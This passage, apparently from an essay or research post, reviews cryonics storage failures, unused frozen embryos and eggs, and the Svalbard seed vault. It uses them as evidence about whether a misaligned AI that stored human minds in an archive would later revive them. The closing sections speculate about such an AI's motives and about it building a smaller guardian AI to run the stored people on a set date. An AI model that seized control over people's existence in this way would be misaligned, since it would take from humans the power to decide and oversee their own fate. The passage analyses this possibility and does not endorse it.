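Nine cryonics patients were lost at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, where Robert Nelson of the Cryonics Society of California stored them in capsules in an underground vault. Four of them arrived in May 1970 in a single capsule. After their relatives stopped paying, Nelson seems to have let the four bodies thaw by about the end of 1971. Around the middle of 1974, another capsule, which held three people, was found to have been without liquid nitrogen for a long time. The last two, a man and a six-year-old boy, came out of storage in April 1979. Nelson said afterwards, "Who can guarantee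 that you're going to be suspended for 10 or 15 years."

The early cryonics organisations depended on families to keep paying for refrigeration. According to Song and Dever, grieving relatives usually paid for a year or two and then stopped. Storage failed because they lost interest, long before anyone could attempt a revival.

Besides money, monitoring and maintenance were problems. Nicholas DeBlasio, a policeman, looked after his wife's capsule himself in a vault in Butler, New Jersey. He had a strong personal interest in keeping her frozen, but he checked the capsule only every seven weeks, and it had no instruments for measuring its temperature or liquid nitrogen level. In 1978, someone broke the ice on the lid with a heavy object and caused a leak. After repairs and further failures, DeBlasio gave up in July 1980, and his wife and another woman stored with her were buried.

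James Bedford, whom Nelson's group froze in January 1967, is the only person frozen before 1974 who is still frozen. His relatives took his body away at once, and his son kept it frozen in several places for about two decades before giving it to Alcor.

Organisations founded in the 1970s learned from these failures and asked for enough money in advance to pay for storage from the interest. *A Mathematical Model of Alcor’s Economic Survival* puts Alcor's fund for patient care at $17.3 million in 2022, or about $70,000 for each of its 248 patients. A real return of 2% would provide $1,400 a year for each patient. Perry reports that failures have become quite rare.

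The number of people in storage has grown into the hundreds. The Cryonics Institute (2024) in Michigan counted 264 human patients on 1 December 2024. In October 2026, the science director of the Russian company KrioRus put the worldwide total at 740, with 566 in the United States and 109 in Russia (Tyulyubaeva, 2026, *Россия — вторая в мире по количеству криосохраненных тел после США*). KrioRus sells cryonics, but its US figure is close to what one would expect from the two largest American organisations.

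These records show that assuming a constant risk can be very misleading. The early record roughly matches losing a quarter of the patients each year, which would leave about one in 18 after ten years. At that rate, Bedford would have had about a one in 23.5 million chance of still being frozen in 2026, so the risk evidently fell a great deal once he had better keepers. An AI's archive could likewise face most of its danger in the first years.

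Cryonics cannot tell us whether the last step would happen, because nobody knows how to revive any of these people.

### Embryos and seeds

Frozen embryos are better evidence about the last step, because clinics have long known how to use them. RAND's *How Many Frozen Human Embryos Are Available for Research?* reports that US clinics held 396,526 embryos on 11 April 2002, and that 88.2% of them were meant for building families. But according to *Analysis of Surplus Cryopreserved Blastocysts in Fresh Donor Oocyte Cycles*, more than half of the nearly two million embryos that US clinics froze between 2004 and 2013 were not later transferred to a womb.

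Patients often freeze several embryos to be sure of having one or two children, and no longer need the rest once they have succeeded. Forgetting is not the main reason embryos go unused. *Nations fertility clinics struggle with a growing number of abandoned embryos* (2019) describes a clinic where patients had abandoned 21% of the embryos. An internal study suggested that they did so partly because of the number of children they already had and partly because of money. Storage typically costs $500 to $1,000 a year.

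Few people in Denmark came back for embryos stored for more than five years, although these embryos worked about as well as younger ones. Until the law changed, clinics had to destroy embryos after five years. Public clinics destroyed an average of 1,399 a year between 2017 and 2019, according to *Effects of prolonged embryo cryopreservation after fertility treatment in Denmark*. Clinics can now keep embryos until the woman turns 46. Between October 2020 and March 2024, 284 of 14,677 transfers, or 1.9%, used embryos more than five years old, and 84 children were born from them. About 31% of these transfers led to a birth, compared with 32% for younger embryos, a difference that could easily be chance. The 1.9% may understate later demand, because clinics had already destroyed many of the older embryos before the law changed.

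People also freeze eggs or embryos as insurance, and they use these even less often. HealthDay's *few women return to use frozen eggs* reports that only 5.7% of patients who froze eggs by choice between 2014 and 2016 came back for them within five to seven years. For embryos frozen before a medical treatment that can damage fertility, *Female fertility preservation for family planning* cites rates of use as low as 10%. Some of these patients may return later, and others had children without needing what they had stored, so low use doesn't necessarily mean the insurance failed.

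The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in 2008 on a Norwegian island in the Arctic, is a backup that was used when it was needed. It holds duplicate seeds for gene banks around the world, and each gene bank still owns what it deposited. War in Syria cut off an international research centre for dry-land farming from its gene bank near Aleppo. In 2015, the centre withdrew about 38,000 samples from Svalbard and grew new seeds from them in Lebanon and Morocco. It began returning duplicates to Svalbard in 2017, and made further withdrawals that year and in 2019. The centre withdrew the seeds quickly because it still existed, needed them for its work, and had the right to take them.

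### Who would want the archive run

In all these cases, the stored material depended on someone outside the store who still wanted something from it. Perry concluded that only people who have arranged their own preservation should look after frozen patients, because they have a personal reason to make the system work. He followed this rule himself, joining Alcor as care services manager in 1987 and working there for nearly four decades, according to the Cryonics Society. Alcor preserved his brain after his death in April 2026.

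Cryonics organisations also try to give people a reason to revive their patients. Alcor describes its trusts as a way to build up money for revival as well as storage, and some estate planners recommend adding financial rewards for whoever succeeds. The courts offer some protection too. After the failures at Chatsworth, relatives sued, and a court found Nelson liable for fraud.

An AI's archive would have none of this by default. The people with the strongest interest in being revived would be the ones in storage, and they could not pay, complain or sue. Any survivors might want their families back, but they could not force the AI to revive them, so revival would depend on the AI's own interest.

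If the AI wanted people to live, it would stay interested in running them until it did so, unless something else satisfied that interest, as happens with parents who have enough children. If it wanted to sell them, it would have a reason to keep the archive in good condition but would leave the revival to the buyer. If it kept them as insurance, it might never run them, since most eggs that people freeze as insurance stay frozen.

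A misaligned AI that wanted to run people later could build a smaller AI whose only goal was to protect the stored people and start running them on a set date, with enough computing power reserved to do so. But once computing power was no longer scarce, the misaligned AI could just as easily run the people itself, so an AI that set a much later date would need another reason to wait.
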